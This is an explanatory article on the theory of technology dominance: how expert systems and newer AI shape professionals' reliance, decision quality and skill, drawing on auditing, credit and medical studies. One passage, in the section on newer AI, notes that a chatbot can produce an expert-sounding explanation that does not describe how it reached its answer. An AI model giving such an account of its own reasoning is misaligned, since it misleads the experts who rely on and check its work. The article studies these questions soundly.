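# Technology dominance: how much automation human judgement in knowledge work can bear

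## Where the theory came from and what it claims

The theory of technology dominance (TTD) describes how software that gives expert advice affects the professionals who use it. Accounting researchers Vicky Arnold and Steve Sutton published it in 1998. Its eight propositions cover when professionals rely on such software, when that reliance leads to worse decisions, and how years of it may weaken their skills and their profession's knowledge. The theory began in auditing, and researchers have since applied it to tax work, insolvency, medicine, marketing and corporate finance. Arnold and Sutton now use "intelligent system" for any software that gives advice or guidance on a judgement task, from the rule-based programs of the 1980s to today's language models.

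### An auditor and a loan file

In 1985 Peat, Marwick, Mitchell & Co., one of the large accounting firms, was building CFILE, a program for auditors of banks. A bank sets aside a reserve to cover loans that won't be repaid, and the auditor has to judge whether the reserve is large enough. To do this with CFILE, the auditor entered a loan's size, due date and collateral, then answered a series of on-screen questions about the borrower (Kelly, Ribar and Willingham, 1986, *Interim Report on the Development of an Expert System*).

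Their worked example is a loan of $150,000 to an invented company. One question is whether the bank's loan officer seems to consider the borrower's ability to pay its short-term bills strong, moderate or weak. Kelly and colleagues ran the file twice and changed only that answer. In one run the program rated the borrower's financial condition as weak and gave a reserve of 25 to 34 percent of the loan, before counting collateral. In the other it rated the condition as moderate and gave no reserve. The borrower had pledged bank deposits, and once the program counted them, the first run also ended with no reserve. On an unsecured loan, that one answer would have changed the reserve by $37,500 to $51,000. Both printouts end with a sentence for the auditor to sign: "I agree with the conclusion suggested by the system and the underlying reasoning."

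An auditor who has read hundreds of credit files knows how far to trust a loan officer's optimism, and would probably notice that it had eliminated a reserve. An auditor new to banks might answer the question, read the result and sign off without noticing.

Kelly and colleagues tried CFILE on 16 loans at four client banks. The testers were two partners and one senior accountant, the rank that would normally do this job, who had never audited a bank. Without the program, the senior agreed with the partners on 69 percent of the loans. With it, the senior changed four decisions, two towards the partners' view and two away from it. Different users could also get different results from the program for the same loan. Everyone arrived at no reserve on the ten easy loans, but on the other six the users' results matched in only five of 16 comparisons. Kelly and colleagues blamed unclear questions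 and the program's limited knowledge, and they warned against drawing negative conclusions from the test. A test with one senior and 16 loans proves very little, but CFILE had agreed with the partner who helped to design it on nine loans out of ten. Arnold and Sutton later tried to explain something close to this pattern, in which a tool works for its own expert but less reliably for a novice.

### Why the firms built expert systems, and why they stopped

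CFILE was an expert system. *An Introduction to Artificial Intelligence and Expert Systems* (1987), which the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants wrote for its members, defines an expert system as a program that imitates the way a human expert thinks through a specialised problem. Such a system has a knowledge base of facts and rules of thumb that engineers have collected from experts, mostly in "if... then..." form, and an inference engine that matches those rules to the facts the user types in. One CFILE rule combined two fairly weak measures of a borrower's ready money with a loan officer's strong opinion and rated the borrower's short-term position as moderate.

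Knowledge work is work whose product is an analysis, a judgement or a piece of advice. Professional judgement is the part of that work that can't be done by formula. According to the AICPA report, many people see the ability to draw conclusions from fairly subjective information as the hallmark of a professional. That ability is unusually hard to check in auditing. Kelly and colleagues pointed out that auditors often cannot find out whether a judgement was correct, so the profession grades the process documented in the working papers. The AICPA contrasted this with medicine, where a patient's failure to recover is evidence of a bad diagnosis, whereas a wrong answer from an audit system could go unnoticed for some time.

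The firms had good business reasons to build these systems anyway. Expertise was scarce and expensive. No single auditor could know farm banks, oil-and-gas lenders and the very largest banks equally well, and the people who did know them could not work on every audit that needed them. The AICPA noted that a firm would never lose an expert system to retirement, death or a competitor. Such a system would also let junior staff handle work that otherwise called for more training. Coopers & Lybrand, another of the large firms, encoded the knowledge of more than thirty senior tax and audit staff in ExperTAX, a system with over three thousand rules, frames and facts. ExperTAX replaced paper questionnaires that junior accountants had often filled in without seeing why an item mattered, and it could display a reason for each question.

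The AICPA report already contained the worry that TTD would formalise. If users relied on the systems and never sharpened their judgement by trial and error, it was unclear where the next generation of experts would come from. The same passage offered some reassurance, because accountants' earlier fear that computerised tax returns would ruin the skills of tax professionals looked overstated by 1987.

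Sutton, Arnold and Holt (2022) recall in *An Extension of the Theory of Technology Dominance* that the major firms had "all but abandoned" their efforts about a decade after the enthusiasm. How far the retreat went depends on what one counts. Gray and colleagues (2014) concluded that research on expert systems in accounting and their use in practice had waned since the late 1990s. Sutton, Holt and Arnold (2016), in *The reports of my death are greatly exaggerated*, counted artificial intelligence more broadly and found only a slight lull. Stand-alone expert systems did fall out of favour, and attention shifted to building similar components into larger software. Arnold and Sutton wanted to know why the original systems had achieved so little and how firms might use such systems better.

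### The eight propositions

The theory depends mostly on two terms, reliance and dominance. Reliance means taking the system's process and output into account when making one's own decision, and it comes in degrees. TheorizeIt's *Theory of Technology Dominance* (2011), a reference page for information-systems researchers, describes dominance as the system, rather than its user, taking "primary control of a decision making process". Dominance requires reliance, but a person can rely heavily on a system and still make the decision.

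The first four propositions concern reliance.

1. Among people with little or moderate experience of a task, those with less experience rely more on the system.
2. People rely on the system more as the task becomes more complex.
3. When experienced people face a complex task, they rely more on a system they know well.
4. When experienced people face a complex task, they rely more on a system that works through it the way they would.

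The next two concern the quality of decisions in the short term.

5. When the user's expertise does not match the system's, the risk of a poor decision is greater the less expert the user is.
6. When the user's expertise does match the system's, more reliance goes with better decisions.

The last two concern the long term.

7. The longer auditors go on using a system, the more of their own ability they lose in the work it covers.
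8. The more widely and the longer a field uses such systems, the less its knowledge grows.

A novice relies on the system because there is no other feasible way to do the task. An expert can manage without it, so consults it only when the task is hard, the system is familiar and its reasoning suits the expert's own way of thinking. The fifth proposition follows from the novice's lack of expertise. The user has to gather and interpret the information that goes into the system, and the output is only as good as that work. The user also has to judge whether the output is reasonable. The loan officer's opinion in CFILE is a small example of both problems.

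The seventh proposition concerns deskilling, which takes two forms. Experts can lose a skill if they stop using it, and beginners may never acquire it because the system now does the work that beginners used to learn from.

Together, the propositions suggest why firms abandoned their expert systems. The firms meant them largely for juniors, who would depend on them and were least able to catch their mistakes, while the experts who could have used them well had little reason to. This is plausible, but a firm could also have dropped a system simply because of its cost. The AICPA had warned in 1987 that building expert systems would probably take substantial capital and skill.

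TTD is easy to confuse with the better-known technology acceptance models, which predict whether people will adopt and use a tool. Sutton and colleagues distinguish the two in their 2022 paper. Accounting firms increasingly require their staff to use particular systems, which largely settles the question of adoption but leaves open how much the output influences an auditor's conclusions and whether it improves them. Under an acceptance model, a junior auditor who uses the program every day and accepts all its output would count as a success.

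### The electronic colleague

In their sixth proposition, Arnold and Sutton claimed that intelligent systems can improve decisions, assuming a particular design that they called the electronic colleague. It is modelled on a conversation between two human experts. The system and its user each contribute knowledge and a point of view, and each responds to the other. Control of the decision passes back and forth, but the user always keeps some of it. Arnold and Sutton had earlier research to build on. Trotman and colleagues had found in 1983 that pairs make better decisions than individuals, and Hale and Kasper had reported in 1989 that results suffer when either the computer or the human dominates.

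CFILE met part of this description. The auditor could call up the rule behind any question, or change an answer and see how the result changed. Kelly and colleagues hoped that this openness would prevent "blanket acceptance or rejection". But the exchange still ran mostly in one direction, with the program supplying questions and the auditor supplying answers. On the flight to the bank for the field test, one of the two partners had read a magazine article that was hopeful about a troubled borrower's recovery. He recommended a reserve of 50 percent, while the other partner, who mentioned no such article, recommended 75. Two colleagues discussing the file would soon have brought up the article, but CFILE had little room for such information.

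The electronic colleague also needs a human who has something to contribute and who stays engaged. A firm that buys a system so that less experienced people can do the work usually fails to meet the first condition, however the software is designed.

### Whether to automate at all

By 2018 Sutton and Arnold were more concerned with what would happen if new systems succeeded than with why old ones had failed. In *How Much Automation Is Too Much?*, Sutton, Arnold and Holt (2018) complained that accounting researchers kept asking whether they could fix a problem through automation and rarely whether they should. They warned that automation might not be the most effective solution, that replacing a person might be wrong in itself, and that displacing many knowledge workers might harm society even where each replacement made sense to the firm.

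Sutton and colleagues took their historical parallel from Harry Braverman, who in 1974 described how managers had broken skilled manual work into small pieces that almost anyone could learn. Craftsmen lost their pride in the work and became easy to replace, and machines could eventually take over the pieces. Sutton and colleagues see this happening in offices. Their main example is an accounting firm that Dowling and Leech studied in 2014. New auditors felt that the firm's audit software made them more capable, but experienced reviewers were frustrated because it would not let them proceed to the high-risk areas until they had signed off every minor working paper. Sutton and colleagues thought the new auditors looked much like assembly-line workers.

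Braverman's argument was harsher than Arnold and Sutton's use of it. According to *The Concept of Appropriation as a Heuristic* (2008), he held that employers design technology to increase managers' control as well as output, and that workers become easier to manage once their knowledge is separated from them. Arnold and Sutton treat lost skill as an unintended consequence. The difference matters in practice because a firm will want to correct an accident but has less reason to correct a loss of skill that makes its staff cheaper to replace. *Labor, Capital, and Machine* (2026), a paper on labour theory for researchers in human-computer interaction, notes an objection from Braverman's critics that new technology can create a demand for new skills even while it downgrades existing work. The 2018 essay raises one such possibility, that professionals might develop a distinct expertise in choosing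 the right AI components for each step of a decision.

Their ethical argument goes back to work that Sutton and Arnold published with a third author in 1997. It uses the "veil of ignorance", a thought experiment that the philosopher John Rawls made famous, in which people choose rules without knowing what place they will have in the resulting society. Here the chooser does not know whether they will be the displaced expert or someone who benefits from the system. Sutton and colleagues also argue, on more utilitarian grounds, that any calculation of benefit and harm has to include every expert. Sacrificing one person's expertise so that many others can use it may look right in a single case, but as a general rule it exposes all experts to replacement.

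Neither argument shows that the expert should stay. A person behind the veil might also turn out to be a client who could never afford a tax adviser. Richard and Daniel Susskind, who have written on the future of the professions, defend automation because it would bring such people affordable help. Sutton and colleagues do not say what people behind the veil would choose. They call their discussion exploratory and admit that it "does not yield answers".

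### What the 2023 extension adds

The 2018 essay pointed out that researchers had plenty of cases in which professionals deferred to a system or lost a skill, but very little idea of how it happened. The extended theory, TTD2, is an attempt to explain the causes. It circulated as the 2022 working paper before the journal version, Sutton, Arnold and Holt's *An Extension of the Theory of Technology Dominance*, appeared in 2023.

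The working paper leaves the original eight propositions almost intact. Its main change in wording is to replace "cognitive fit" with "cognitive congruence", which means how closely the system's way of solving a task matches the way the user thinks an expert would solve it. The older term rested on the assumption that users knew the best method, but most of the people in the experiments were experienced without being experts. A larger change is the addition of nineteen sub-propositions under the last four propositions, with separate accounts for novices and experts.

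Novices spend their effort on getting through the system's screens and have less left for the underlying decision. They check less, so they overlook the system's omissions and follow it when it is wrong. Because the work gets done, they also come to overrate what they know. Sutton and colleagues expect all this to be worse with a restrictive system, one that forces the user through a fixed sequence of steps, because finishing the sequence takes only surface-level knowledge.

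The risk for experts is that they stop using the knowledge they already have. Some designers recommend adaptive systems, which let an expert leave a decision to the software. Sutton and colleagues predict that experts under time pressure will do this more and more often. The resulting skill lay-off, a period in which the system does the task and the expert does not practise it, moves the expert back towards a novice's level and mistakes. Sutton and colleagues expect collaborative design, and openness about how the system reaches its recommendations, to counteract this.

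The extension is less definite than the original about effects on the profession. According to one new sub-proposition, discussion within a profession will stagnate after prolonged use of intelligent systems. According to another, designing and applying the systems may itself change what the profession knows. Both could be true of different fields or periods, but including both makes it harder to say what evidence would count against the eighth proposition.

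Many of the proposed causes are also borrowed from research on other kinds of technology. The idea that users check a system's output carelessly comes from research into automated monitoring and warning systems, such as those in aircraft cockpits, and the idea that they overestimate their own knowledge comes from studies of people using Internet search engines. Sutton and colleagues acknowledge that researchers still have to test whether either effect occurs when a professional works through a judgement with an interactive system.

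## When workers rely on a system

Arnold and Sutton gave half of their eight propositions to reliance, because a system can't dominate a user who ignores it. Sutton and colleagues condense this part of the theory into one line:

reliance = ƒ(task expertise, task complexity, familiarity, cognitive congruence)

The ƒ means only "depends on". The theory states whether each factor raises or lowers reliance, and for which users, but it gives no weights, so nobody can calculate a level of reliance from it.

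### The four factors

Task expertise is where the user falls between novice and expert at the task, including how far they have worked out their own ways of doing it. Task complexity is how hard the user has to think to do the task, so the same loan can be complex for one auditor and routine for another. Familiarity is how comfortable the user is with the system, or a similar one, through earlier use or training. The fourth factor, cognitive congruence, is how closely the system's method matches the one the user would expect an expert to use.

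Proposition 1 predicts that people with less experience will rely on a system more, because they have no better answer of their own. In *The Role of Complexity Within Intelligent Decision Aids on User Reliance*, a doctoral thesis on credit decisions, Williams (2020) argues that experts, who already have a workable answer, will rely on the system only if doing so saves mental work.

Proposition 2 predicts that users rely more on a system as tasks get harder. In 1998 it applied to everyone, but the extended theory limits it to users with moderate or high experience. Sutton and colleagues describe their changes to the first four propositions as minor, but this one means the theory no longer predicts that trainees will rely more on the system as the work gets harder. Trainees presumably rely on it heavily anyway.

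Proposition 3 concerns familiarity, which matters to experienced people partly because an unfamiliar tool makes it harder for them to use what they know. Williams describes a 1992 experiment by Mackay, Barr and Kletke in which 18 people worked with the spreadsheet program Lotus 1-2-3. Some knew only the program, others only the task. Participants' comments suggested that people who didn't know the program well had trouble applying their expertise.

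Proposition 4 adds cognitive congruence, and the extended version assumes that the user already knows the system and finds the task complex. Experts can compare the system's method with their own only if they can see how the system works. In 2008 Al-Natour and colleagues measured something similar by asking users how closely a system's process and conclusions resembled their own. This resemblance is easier to measure than a match with the best possible method.

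TheorizeIt reduces the four propositions to two: users rely on a system when they have little experience, or when they are high on all four factors. Reliance can therefore be high at both ends of the experience scale, which makes the theory awkward to test. A researcher who only compares juniors with seniors could find that either group relies more, depending on the task and the tool.

It is also unclear how strict the second route is. Sutton and colleagues write that an expert will rely on a system only if all four conditions are met. Later they object to reading the model as a chain of requirements, and suggest that an expert who uses a system repeatedly may balance the complexity of a decision against how comfortable they are with the system. On this looser reading, an expert could rely on a clumsy tool if the task were very hard.

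### A junior and a partner with the same file

Suppose a second-year auditor and a partner both open the file on a bank's loan to a hotel group, and their firm's system recommends a reserve of 30 percent. The junior has never set a reserve and doesn't know which three of the file's forty pages matter. They have no method of their own to compare with the system's, so it makes little difference whether the system is new to them or whether an expert would find its method odd. The junior enters the data and accepts 30 percent, and would do the same for a much simpler loan.

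The partner's method is to look first at the hotels' bookings and then at what the buildings would sell for. With a simple, well-secured loan, the partner would decide before finishing the system's questions. This loan is harder because six subsidiaries have guaranteed one another's debts, and the partner would welcome some help. But if the firm installed the system last week, the partner can't tell whether a strange result comes from the loan itself or from a mistake in entering its details.

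After a year of use, that problem goes away. The partner may still discount the result if the system depends mostly on the borrower's payment record, which reveals little about a hotel group that has just lost its largest customer. If the system also uses bookings and resale values, its figure of 30 percent is worth examining. The partner, who had arrived at 20, checks why the figures differ, notices a guarantee they had overlooked, and settles on 25.

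Both people relied on the system. The junior did so because they had no alternative, so the factors that would affect a choice between alternatives had almost no effect. The partner did have an alternative, and any of the other three factors could have led the partner to choose it instead.

### What the tests found

*Determinants of reliance* (Hampton, 2005) is the only experiment Sutton and colleagues know of that tested all four propositions together. They report that it strongly supported all of them except the one about familiarity. That exception is little evidence against the theory, because every participant rated their familiarity as high, on a questionnaire that, according to Williams, asked mainly how comfortable they were with the interface. Hampton therefore had no unfamiliar users to compare them with. A 2014 study of physicians by Goddard and colleagues, which tested at least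 three of the propositions, had the same problem. It is hard to avoid in an experiment, because people usually need to learn a tool before they can take part.

Jensen, Lowry and colleagues (2010), in *Technology dominance in complex decision making*, built a system to help people judge whether a speaker was lying. They tested it on students, as the novices, and law-enforcement officers, as the professionals, using recorded interviews that contained high-stakes deception. Both groups were more accurate with the system, and the students relied on it more, as proposition 1 predicts.

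Contrary to the theory, the professionals did not use the system significantly differently from the students, and they did not benefit more from it. Arnold and Sutton had expected experienced users to engage with a sophisticated system and get more out of it. Instead, both groups frequently discounted its recommendations, and in many cases the officers did not open the explanation when its recommendation differed from their own judgement.

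That last detail is a problem for proposition 4 in particular. An officer who skips the explanation never finds out whether the system's method resembles their own, so congruence cannot develop. One defence of the theory is that the officers were experienced but not expert. Jensen and colleagues list the assessor's own mistaken beliefs among the things that make lie detection hard, and years of practice may not correct those beliefs. But the participants in most tests of the theory were also experienced but not expert, so accepting this defence would also weaken the evidence for the theory.

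Williams studied the question outside the laboratory, in a thesis that uses records from a large financial firm whose staff rate the credit risk of business customers. A system picks one of its statistical models, estimates the chance that the customer will default within twelve months, and converts this into a rating on a 27-point scale. Staff can accept the rating or start a process to override it.

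Williams started with a log of 129,614 scoring actions from June to August 2019, but excluded 100,619 because the system had generated them without a user's decision or staff had scored the customer by hand. Williams then drew 250 users at random from more than 1,300. The final analysis covers 4,940 decisions, of which users rejected 512, or 10.4 percent. Sutton and colleagues write that Williams examined over 100,000 assessments and found strong support for every part of the reliance model, but the thesis supports neither claim.

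| Factor | How Williams measured it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Experience | Job title, on a five-step scale | More senior staff accepted more ratings |
| Familiarity | Number of uses during the period | No significant effect |
| Cognitive fit | Days of use with the same statistical model | No significant effect in the main analysis |
| Task complexity | Not measured | None |

The result for experience runs against the theory. Each step up in seniority raised the odds of accepting a rating by about 45 percent (a log-odds coefficient of 0.369). The theory's second route allows senior workers to rely heavily on a system, but only when the other factors are also high, and Williams found no sign that familiarity or fit explained the result.

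In a footnote, Sutton and colleagues suggest that the complexity of each statistical model could serve as a proxy for the complexity of the task. Williams measured model complexity by counting the variables, factors and interactions in each model. Users accepted fewer ratings from the more complex models, which contradicts proposition 2 if the proxy is fair. The finding is fragile, though, because in an alternative analysis in the appendix, complexity has no significant effect while cognitive fit does. The effect of seniority remains in that analysis.

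None of this refutes the theory, because job title is a rough guide to expertise and days of use are a very indirect measure of how closely two methods match. The sample also excluded 10,904 cases in which staff bypassed the statistical models and rated the customer on their own judgement, which Williams says could reasonably count as rejecting the system. If senior staff tended to do this when they had doubts, the remaining decisions would be the ones where they already agreed with the system. Still, the thesis does not strongly support the reliance model, and the best evidence remains the narrower experimental finding that novices rely more.

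### Algorithm aversion and algorithm appreciation

Algorithm aversion is people's tendency to avoid an algorithm's advice even when it would serve them better than a human's. Sutton and colleagues credit Dietvorst and colleagues with coining the term in 2015. In 2019 Logg and colleagues reported the opposite tendency, algorithm appreciation. Across seven experiments, people generally gave more weight to advice from an algorithm than from a person, on both subjective and objective questions. Experienced professionals did not show the same appreciation. When Logg's team asked academic researchers to predict the results, over 85 percent expected aversion.

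Sutton and colleagues argue that TTD already covers both aversion and appreciation, as the two ends of a scale from non-reliance to reliance. Expertise helps to determine where a person falls on that scale. They regard Logg's professionals as support for proposition 1, but the professionals fit the theory's account of experts better, since proposition 1 only covers people with low to moderate experience. A professional who meets an unfamiliar algorithm in an experiment, with no chance to see how it works, lacks both familiarity and congruence. The theory predicts that this person will set the advice aside.

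The theory less easily explains why a layperson would refuse an algorithm that performs better than they do. By proposition 1, that person should be among the most willing to rely on it. Sutton and colleagues cite evidence that such reluctance fades with experience. In a 2021 study by Filiz and colleagues, people repeatedly predicted whether a share price would rise or fall, and could use an algorithm that was right 70 percent of the time. They soon learned that it outperformed them and switched to it. Sutton and colleagues attribute this to familiarity.

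But the participants had learned that the algorithm was accurate, whereas TTD defines familiarity as being comfortable with a system. An auditor may know a program well and have learned from long use that its reserves are too low. Proposition 3 would predict more reliance from that auditor, though most people would expect less. Accuracy is not one of the four factors. Other researchers have made it the main variable. *Decision aid reliance* (2011) describes an experiment with 403 students that set a system's reliability at five levels between 50 and 90 percent and also varied the pressure on the students to perform. Information about accuracy doesn't always increase reliance, either. Williams cites a 2001 experiment in which 91 decision-makers relied more on a system when the researchers did not tell them how well it predicted.

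The theory also leaves out the choice between a human adviser and an algorithm, which is central to the psychological work. Sutton and colleagues accept this and assume that in a professional firm the system has replaced a colleague, so the auditor can't turn to a person. A 2020 review by Jussupow and colleagues identifies another influence that TTD does not cover: people think better of an algorithm if humans took part in developing it.

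The two bodies of research agree most closely on involvement. In a follow-up study, Dietvorst and colleagues found that people are less averse to an algorithm when they can interact with it, even if the system limits what they can change. Sutton and colleagues see this as support for the electronic colleague. But involvement can also increase reliance without improving the advice. Williams cites a 1998 experiment in which people who chose the information for a system relied on the system more than people who were given the information, even when the information provided was better.

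Jensen, Lowry and Jenkins (2011), in *Effects of Automated and Participative Decision Support in Computer-Aided Credibility Assessment*, had a lie-detection system ask users for their own observations of the speaker. Users became more willing to accept its recommendations, but neither the recommendations nor the users' judgements became more accurate. A firm could therefore use this technique to get staff to accept a system's output without improving accuracy.

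### Trust, self-regard and newer AI

Triki and Weisner (2014), in *Lessons From The Literature On The Theory Of Technology Dominance*, reviewed the research on TTD and concluded that the model needed four more factors: initial trust, trust built through use, confidence, and explanation. They linked these to the original framework through five new propositions. Trust built through use would help explain the Filiz result, because it lets a user respond to a system's record. The extended theory still uses only the original four factors, which makes it simpler but leaves out some reasons for accepting or refusing advice that have little to do with the task.

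In *What's Really Behind AI Aversion in Auditing?*, Peecher, Pietsch and colleagues (2026) found one such reason. They asked highly experienced auditors to rank their professional skills. Most put analytical thinking and problem solving near the top, and data analytics and IT near the bottom. The auditors then wrote about the importance of either their strongest or their weakest skills, before assessing a client's proposed discount rate, which converts future income into a value today.

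In one experiment, a valuation specialist told auditors that a client's rate was aggressive. The specialist's qualifications and conclusion were always the same, but in some versions the specialist had relied heavily on AI. Auditors who had just written about their weakest skills were significantly more likely to discount the AI-reliant advice and rated the specialist as less competent, but those who had written about their strongest skills did not. In a second experiment, auditors who had reflected on their strengths gave AI-reliant advice more weight than a neutral group did.

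A short writing exercise changed how much the auditors relied on the advice, though it can't have changed their expertise, the difficulty of the valuation or how well they knew the AI. Peecher and colleagues think the auditors were protecting their self-regard against the suggestion that their profession no longer valued what they were good at. Dismissing the specialist made their audits worse, because it made them more likely to accept the client's aggressive figure. The advice reached them through a human specialist, so they might respond differently to an AI system they used themselves.

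The four factors are also harder to apply to a chatbot built on a language model. CFILE assessed loans and Jensen's system assessed speakers, but a chatbot will attempt both tasks. In TTD, expertise is specific to a task, so a tax lawyer may be an expert when asking the chatbot about a tax treaty and a novice when asking it about an employment dispute. The lawyer's familiarity with the chatbot carries over from one task to the other, even if the lawyer has never checked its answers on employment law.

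Congruence becomes less dependable too. An expert system could show the rule that produced its answer, but a chatbot can write an explanation that reads like an expert's reasoning and may not describe how it produced the answer. An expert who judges congruence by that explanation could see a close match with their own reasoning where none exists. If the reliance model is right, that expert is likely to rely heavily on the chatbot for complex work, but the auditors in the 2026 experiments show that some experts will have reasons to resist.

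### When the employer requires the tool

The main objection to the reliance model is that many professionals no longer choose whether to use a system. If the junior and the partner both have to use their firm's system, their expertise and familiarity may seem irrelevant. Sutton and colleagues reply that reliance is a matter of degree, because even an auditor who has to run the system still decides how much weight to give its output.

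Evidence from the financial firm in Williams's thesis supports this reply. The system was part of normal business there, but staff still overrode about one rating in ten. They also used the bypass for more than a third of the roughly 30,000 scoring actions that involved a user.

A continuum is hard to observe, however. Williams recorded each decision as accepted or rejected, so a manager who spent an hour checking a rating and agreed with it looks the same in the data as one who clicked "accept" without reading. In the hotel example, the junior accepted the recommended figure and the partner changed it, so this measure would record the partner as not relying on the system at all. To test the reply properly, researchers would need to know what users thought before they saw the system's answer and how much their views changed afterwards.

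A mandate can also change reliance in a way the four factors don't capture. At Williams's firm, users who accepted a rating had nothing more to do, while those who rejected it had to start an override and get approval. Some users will accept a rating they doubt because the difference isn't worth the paperwork. If the firm added another form to the override process, acceptance would probably rise, even if the staff, customers and system stayed the same.

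## When reliance makes decisions worse

In their fifth and sixth propositions, Arnold and Sutton predict that when a user relies on a system, a mismatch between the user's expertise and the system's makes a poor decision more likely, especially for novices. When the two match, they predict that reliance can improve the decision.

Read strictly, the fifth proposition compares more expert with less expert users of the same system. Novices usually make worse decisions than experts even without software, so this comparison alone can't show that the software did harm. Sutton and colleagues' 2018 essay makes the stronger claim that people can make worse decisions because a technology dominates them. To test that, researchers need to compare users with similar people working without the system, which many of the studies don't do.

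### How a novice goes wrong

Suppose the firm's system asks the junior auditor whether the hotel group has a stable income to repay its loan. The junior answers yes because last year's accounts show steady profits. In a letter further back in the file, the group's largest customer ends its contract, but the junior doesn't see why this matters. The system applies sound rules to the wrong answer and recommends a reserve of 5 percent.

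An experienced auditor could still catch the mistake, since 5 percent is far too low for a hotel group that has just lost its main customer. The junior doesn't know what a normal figure would be, so 5 percent seems as plausible as 30. Sutton and colleagues trace novices' poor decisions to weaknesses at both stages, in collecting and interpreting the information that goes into the system and in judging whether the answer that comes out is reasonable.

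Researchers used to attribute such cases to "overreliance", a label Sutton and colleagues consider too broad. It suggests that the junior should have trusted the system less, but a junior who distrusts the 5 percent has no better figure to use. A chatbot doesn't remove the difficulty, because it has no fixed list of questions. The junior has to decide which pages to upload and what to ask, and may leave out the letter.

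The partner is in the position the sixth proposition describes. They understand the letter and answer the question correctly, so the system's figure is a useful check on their own, but only if they keep comparing the two.

### Dominance, automation bias, complacency and justified trust

Medical researchers who apply TTD tend to write "automation bias" where Arnold and Sutton write "technology dominance", and the 2018 essay treats the two effects as the same. The terms are worth separating because a person can accept a system's answer for different reasons, some of them good.

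Dominance concerns who makes the decision. In a 2019 study by Wortmann, which Sutton and colleagues cite, marketers used a data-analytics system meant to make them more innovative, but they ended up pursuing only the innovations it identified. Some of those ideas may have been excellent, but the system had in effect made the decision for them.

Automation bias occurs when people use a system's output instead of searching for evidence and checking it themselves. The usual example is a pilot who responds to a cockpit warning without first reading the instruments that would show whether anything is wrong.

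People who monitor a system become complacent when they check it less than its error rate warrants. Suppose an accountant reviews the output of a program that matches invoices to payments. After six months without finding a mistake, the accountant checks one batch in fifty instead of one in ten, and misses a run of duplicate payments. Having other work to do and a long record of success both make complacency worse. Sutton and colleagues suspect that restrictive systems also encourage it, because a program that runs the same way every time feels reliable. Such a program could still miss the same risk on every audit.

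Justified trust can look the same as any of these to an observer. The people in Filiz's share-price experiment also accepted an algorithm's answers, but they had seen it outperform them. It was still wrong 30 percent of the time. A bad result after following a system therefore does not prove bias, and researchers have to ask whether the person had good reason to follow it.

Automation bias leads to two kinds of error. An omission error is missing a problem that the system did not flag, as when a loan system has no rule about lost customers and the auditor never thinks to ask about them. A commission error is following a wrong recommendation without checking it, or despite evidence against it, as when the system recommends releasing a reserve and the auditor agrees even though bank statements in the file show missed payments. Omission errors are probably harder to prevent, because the auditor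 has to look for something that nobody has mentioned rather than check a recommendation that is already on the screen.

### What the older studies found

In Seow's 2011 experiment, a system's design led participants to make omission errors. They had to assess a company's internal controls, the procedures that prevent fraud and mistakes. One version of the system made them mark each control on a list as present or absent. Another gave them a similar list but let them describe strengths and weaknesses in their own words. Sutton and colleagues report that users of the restrictive version were much more likely to miss weaknesses that the system had not prompted them to consider.

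Since the two lists were similar, the difference probably came from how people had to use them. Working down a list of boxes gives the user a natural place to stop, whether or not the list is complete. Malaescu and Sutton found in 2015 that novices prefer systems that lead them through a task. A firm that asks its juniors which version they like may therefore choose the one that makes them miss more.

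In 2002, Masselli and colleagues studied tax software that warned users about items that might attract an audit. Inexperienced taxpayers lost confidence in their decisions and paid more tax than they owed, while more experienced users took the warnings into account without overreacting. Even accurate warnings could have done this harm, because a novice can't tell a small risk from a serious one.

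The 2004 study by Arnold and colleagues of insolvency practitioners, who deal with companies that can't pay their debts, comes closest to testing both propositions at once. Novices who used the system overreacted to new evidence and their judgements became more biased, but when partners, directors and managers used it, their usual biases became weaker. Arnold and Sutton had predicted these opposite effects, but they also co-wrote both this study and the tax study, so independent tests are particularly important.

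In a 2014 study by Goddard and colleagues, a system offered doctors a set of possible diagnoses, and some doctors abandoned their own diagnosis if it was not among them. In 5.2 percent of all cases, the system's omission led to a commission error, in which the doctor replaced a correct diagnosis with a wrong one. More experienced doctors were less prone to this. The 5.2 percent counts only harmful switches. Doctors may also switch from a wrong diagnosis to a right one, and patients as a whole are worse off only if that happens less often.

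### Wrong advice from newer systems

In 2023, Dratsch and colleagues tested how far experience protects people from wrong advice. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes the experiment. Twenty-seven radiologists graded 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust it. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

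When the AI's suggestion was correct, the least experienced readers graded 79.7 percent of scans correctly and the most experienced 82.3 percent. When it was wrong, accuracy fell to 19.8 percent among the least experienced, 24.8 percent among the moderately experienced and 45.5 percent among the most experienced. The gap between novices and experts therefore appeared mainly when the system was wrong, as expected from the fifth proposition. A department head who looked only at cases the system got right could conclude that juniors with AI were as good as seniors.

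Experience protected readers less than the theory suggests. Very experienced readers still gave the wrong grade on more than half of the scans with bad suggestions. As *Augmentation or erosion?* points out, the researchers simulated the AI, so the experiment measures how people respond to advice they think comes from a machine. A real product that was wrong on 30 percent of scans might quickly lose its users' trust.

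Language models could be more misleading because they write so fluently, but the same review found no study that had tested this directly. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues (2025) tested what happens when a language model gives doctors wrong advice. They recruited 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training in AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose whether to consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half of the doctors had access to the model's unaltered recommendations. For the other half, the researchers put deliberate errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases.

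About 70 percent of the doctors in each group chose to consult ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician. Blinded reviewers scored each doctor's reasoning, including the evidence for and against a diagnosis and the next steps. Doctors with unaltered advice averaged 84.9 percent and those with flawed advice 73.3 percent, an adjusted difference of 14 points. Their first-choice diagnoses were correct in 90.5 and 76.1 percent of cases, respectively. The flawed-advice group's results include the three cases in which its advice was unaltered. If both groups did equally well on those, the errors lowered scores by roughly 28 points on the cases they affected.

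Both groups in Qazi's trial had access to ChatGPT, so the result doesn't show whether flawed advice was worse than no advice. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, describes a simulated diagnosis study of 223 health professionals that did make this comparison. Accuracy was significantly lower with wrong AI recommendations than without AI. The review also reports that juniors and non-specialists agree with wrong AI output more often, and that people defer more when an answer is hard to check.

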